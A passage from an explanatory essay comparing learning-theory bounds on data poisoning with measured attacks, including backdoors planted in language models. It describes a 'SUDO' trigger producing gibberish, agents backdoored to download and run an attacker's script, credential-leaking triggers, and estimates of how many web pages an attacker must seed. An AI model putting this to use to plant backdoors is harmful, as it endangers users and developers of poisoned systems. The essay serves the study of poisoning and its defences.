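If the attacker's share η tends to zero as the data grow, so does the optimal error d · η. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that if the attacker can't see the learner's random choices, the learner can train on a random sample of k = √(m/b) of the m training examples, where b is the attacker's budget. The sample contains a poisoned example with probability at most kb/m = √(b/m). With a million examples and b = 1,000, the learner uses 31 examples and avoids all the poison with about 97% probability. Both k and this probability grow with m, so the learner eventually becomes as accurate as we like, although it discards nearly all its data.

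Against an attacker who knows the random choices, the paper uses a vote and also obtains certificates. The combined model need not belong to the original class. For example, a majority vote of linear rules is generally not a linear rule. Hanneke and colleagues show how to replace it with a single linear rule in d dimensions, but with a weaker error bound of order d³ · η.

An attacker who can change a constant share of the data may defeat every learner if the input dimension d is large. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and a linear rule labels each one by which side of a plane through the centre it lies on. In high dimensions, most points on the sphere are within a distance of order 1/√d of any such plane. The attacker can therefore tilt the plane slightly so that the target falls on its other side, then relabel the few training examples that lie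 between the old plane and the new one. When d = 10,000, this requires relabelling at most about 0.2% of the examples for half of all possible targets. The 2021 paper proves that a linear rule can be learned in this setting only if the attacker's budget is much smaller than m/√d.

This is milder than the worst case of Hanneke and colleagues, in which poisoning a share of order 1/d of the data can be enough. So the amount of poison a class of models can tolerate depends on the data distribution as well as the VC dimension.

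### When no model fits the data

All these guarantees weaken when even the best model in the class makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues' deterministic learner then has error at most a constant times the best model's error, plus a term of order d · η. No deterministic learner can guarantee less than about twice the best model's error. For a nearly fair coin, the best error is nearly 50%, so twice that is nearly 100%, which matches the near-certain failure of deterministic learners in the √m theorem.

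The randomised learner of Chornomaz and colleagues avoids the doubling, but it adds √(dη), which is much larger than dη when dη is small. If dη is 1%, then √(dη) is 10%. For the coin, a learner can achieve this rate by picking about 1/η tosses at random and predicting their majority. The attacker controls about one of these tosses on average, and usually needs on the order of √(1/η) of them to change the result.

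If the data contain n tosses split equally among d coins, an attacker who can replace ηn tosses can again concentrate on the target coin and replace a share dη of its tosses. This turns the single-coin rate √η into √(dη). The proof uses random biases for the coins, because otherwise the learner might infer the target's bias from the other coins.

Collecting more data doesn't guarantee that the error eventually falls below this level, even on a fixed distribution. Chornomaz and colleagues prove this using a finite set of distributions. At every sample size, at least one distribution in the set is bad for the learner. Since there are infinitely many sample sizes, at least one of these distributions must be bad at infinitely many of them.

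The positive result is hard to use at realistic scales. It bounds the additional error by 36 · √(ηd) · log(e/(ηd)), which is below 100% only when ηd is less than about four in a million. Even for d = 1, that means fewer than about four poisoned examples per million.

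## How do attacks measured on trained models compare with the theory?

In experiments, attackers often succeed with far fewer poisoned examples than the √m theorem's budget. The best-known cases are backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model links the trigger to the behaviour, and the trigger must then appear in an input when the model is in use.

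### 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a large test of how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each configuration three times with different random seeds.

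The backdoor made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable its tokens are. An increase of more than 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

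Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted the formula (2/n)^(0.9^k) to the success rate, where n is the dataset size and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in n raises the k needed for a given success rate by only about five, whereas a requirement proportional to √n would grow tenfold. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from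 90 to 20.

The study does not show that such backdoors reach users. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour, in which a backdoor makes a command-line agent download and run the attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then applied clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a developer would.

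When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, or roughly half a million short documents, the backdoor survived the clean training. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Given this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command in about half of all single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols in the agent's context, it issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked much better than imitations of the conversations the attacker wanted, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

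With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, across both triggers. The table gives the 32-attempt success rate after all training for the rare-string trigger. Each figure comes from a single training run because computing power was limited. A dash marks a combination that Hu and colleagues do not report.

| Model and training text | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
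| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

These results do not refute the near-constant count. Hu and colleagues measured success after clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were also about an eighth as long. But 250 poisoned documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor, and we can't tell from single runs this noisy whether the count needed for the malicious command grows with the amount of training text.

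Fine-tuning experiments also produce different thresholds. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to plant a backdoor that leaks a user's credentials. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and that no attack with fewer than 750 worked. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters using 23 poisoned examples, which made up 4.2% of a small dataset.

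Results also differ on whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that poisoning a fixed 0.1% of the data had a stronger effect on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both results may be right, because the two teams planted different behaviours and used models of different sizes.

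An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up there. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 72% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Together these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents must try about 190,000 pages. The theorems' tampering budget counts only the examples that reach the training set.

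### Why a constant count is compatible with √m

The √m theorem's budget is always enough, but a smaller one may be too, as with the learner that uses only the first loan file. If documents average 1,000 tokens, Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models trained on about 12 million and 260 million documents. For an event with μ = 1%, the theorem guarantees 99% success with at most about 10,500 and 49,000 replacements, respectively. The 250 poisoned documents are well below both.

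For a backdoor, however, μ is far below 1%. Suppose a model acquires the backdoor exactly when its training text contains at least 250 documents that link the trigger to gibberish, and one honest document in a trillion does so by accident. Then μ, the chance that 260 million honest documents include at least 250 of these, is about 10^(−1389). The theorem's average budget is about 645,000 documents, although the attacker needs only 250. If honest sources never produce such a document, μ is zero and the theorem gives no budget.

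The attacker in the theorem is also limited to examples that honest sampling could have produced, while someone planting a backdoor can write anything. The polynomial-time attacks draw their candidates from the honest source, so in this example they would need about a trillion draws to find one useful document.

The constant count needs a different explanation. In a majority vote over m coin tosses, the attacker has to overcome a random surplus that grows like √m. When a trigger never occurs in the clean documents, there is no surplus to overcome, so the attacker plausibly needs only as many examples as it takes to teach the model a new association.

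Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. They suggest that with only the poisoned lists, training could link the German tendency to either the name or the task of continuing number lists, and it favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without the tendency, so training links the tendency to the name instead. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists,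 however many clean ones they added.

A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data could withstand 250 inserted documents, but it would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

### Correct labels and a chosen input

Attacks on image classifiers come closer to the theorem's setting. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network misclassify one chosen test image without harming its overall accuracy. The attacker alters training images so slightly that a person would still give them their original labels, but the network's internal representation of them resembles that of the target. One poisoned image was enough in transfer learning, where the victim reuses an existing network and retrains only its last part. When the victim trained the whole network,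 the attack needed about 50 images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. Fifty images would be 0.1% of a training set the size of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images). For a set of that size and μ = 1%, the theorem's maximum budget is 679.

These images meet only the weaker definition of a correct-label attack. Their labels are true, but an optimiser chose their pixels, so honest photographers would essentially never produce them. The experiments show that true labels do little to protect a network that accepts such images, but they do not measure how many ordinary photographs an attacker would need.

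Shafahi and colleagues' approach depends on knowing the network's internal descriptions, which are hard to predict if the victim starts from random weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful correct-label attack on networks trained from scratch. The attack searches for poisoned images by estimating how training on them would change the model's answer for the target. This is similar to MUCIO, but it approximates the effect of training instead of repeating the training in full for every candidate.

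Backdoor attacks can be much weaker when the poisoned examples must have correct labels. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two correct-label attacks succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images in the target class. The researchers raised the share to 50% to get attacks strong enough to test their defence. By contrast, the √m theorem's budget is the same whether or not the attacker uses false labels.

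### Attacks on overall accuracy

Backdoors usually leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in several standard classifiers succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The largest drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its data poisoned. Flipping labels, by comparison, visibly lowered overall accuracy.

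How much an attacker can lower overall accuracy depends on the dataset. Some datasets resist the best known attacks on linear classifiers even without a defence. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* proves that, for Gaussian data, linear learners are robust if the classes are far apart compared with their spread and the attacker can choose poisoned points only from a small set. It also finds that these properties largely explain why attacks succeed on some benchmark datasets and fail on others.

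A simple calculation illustrates both properties. Suppose a learner separates two equally common classes by one feature, placing its cutoff halfway between the class averages. Each class has a standard deviation of 1. The attacker adds 3% more examples, all labelled as the lower class and placed at the highest value that the victim's data checks allow. This raises the lower class's average and therefore the cutoff. The table gives the highest allowed value as a distance from the midpoint between the classes.

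| Distance between class averages | Error without attack | Error if values up to 10 pass | Error if values up to 50 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 17.0% | 33.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.3% |

The same 3% of poison adds 18 percentage points of error when the two classes are close together and about a tenth of a point when they are far apart. The cutoff moves by nearly the same distance in both cases, but when the classes are far apart, few honest examples lie in the gap it crosses. An honest training set would almost never produce an error rate of 34% in this example, so the theorem's poisoning budget for causing one is large.

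### What it would cost to run the universal attacks

Each of these experiments uses poison designed for one behaviour, not a universal attack. Designing such poison takes knowledge of how models learn but few training runs. Universal attacks replace nearly all of that knowledge with repeated training.

The one-rejection attack for p-tampering, which needs the least computation of these attacks, would be practical on a small learner. Consider a learner that trains on 1,000 examples in one second, with a 50% chance of the bad event and an attacker who controls 10% of the examples. Each attack takes about 100 training runs and is guaranteed to raise the chance of the bad event by at least 2.3 percentage points. Distinguishing this gain from random variation takes about 1,900 repetitions of the attack, or a little over two days of computing. For the bank's clerk, who controls 1% of 10,000 files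 and starts from μ = 1%, the guaranteed gain is so small that the same test would take about 13 years, even if each training run took only a second.

The stronger attacks require more computation. The attack through ten bribed branches could need 8 billion training runs, which would take about 250 years at one second each. By comparison, the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, which they describe as the largest of its kind, trained 72 models.
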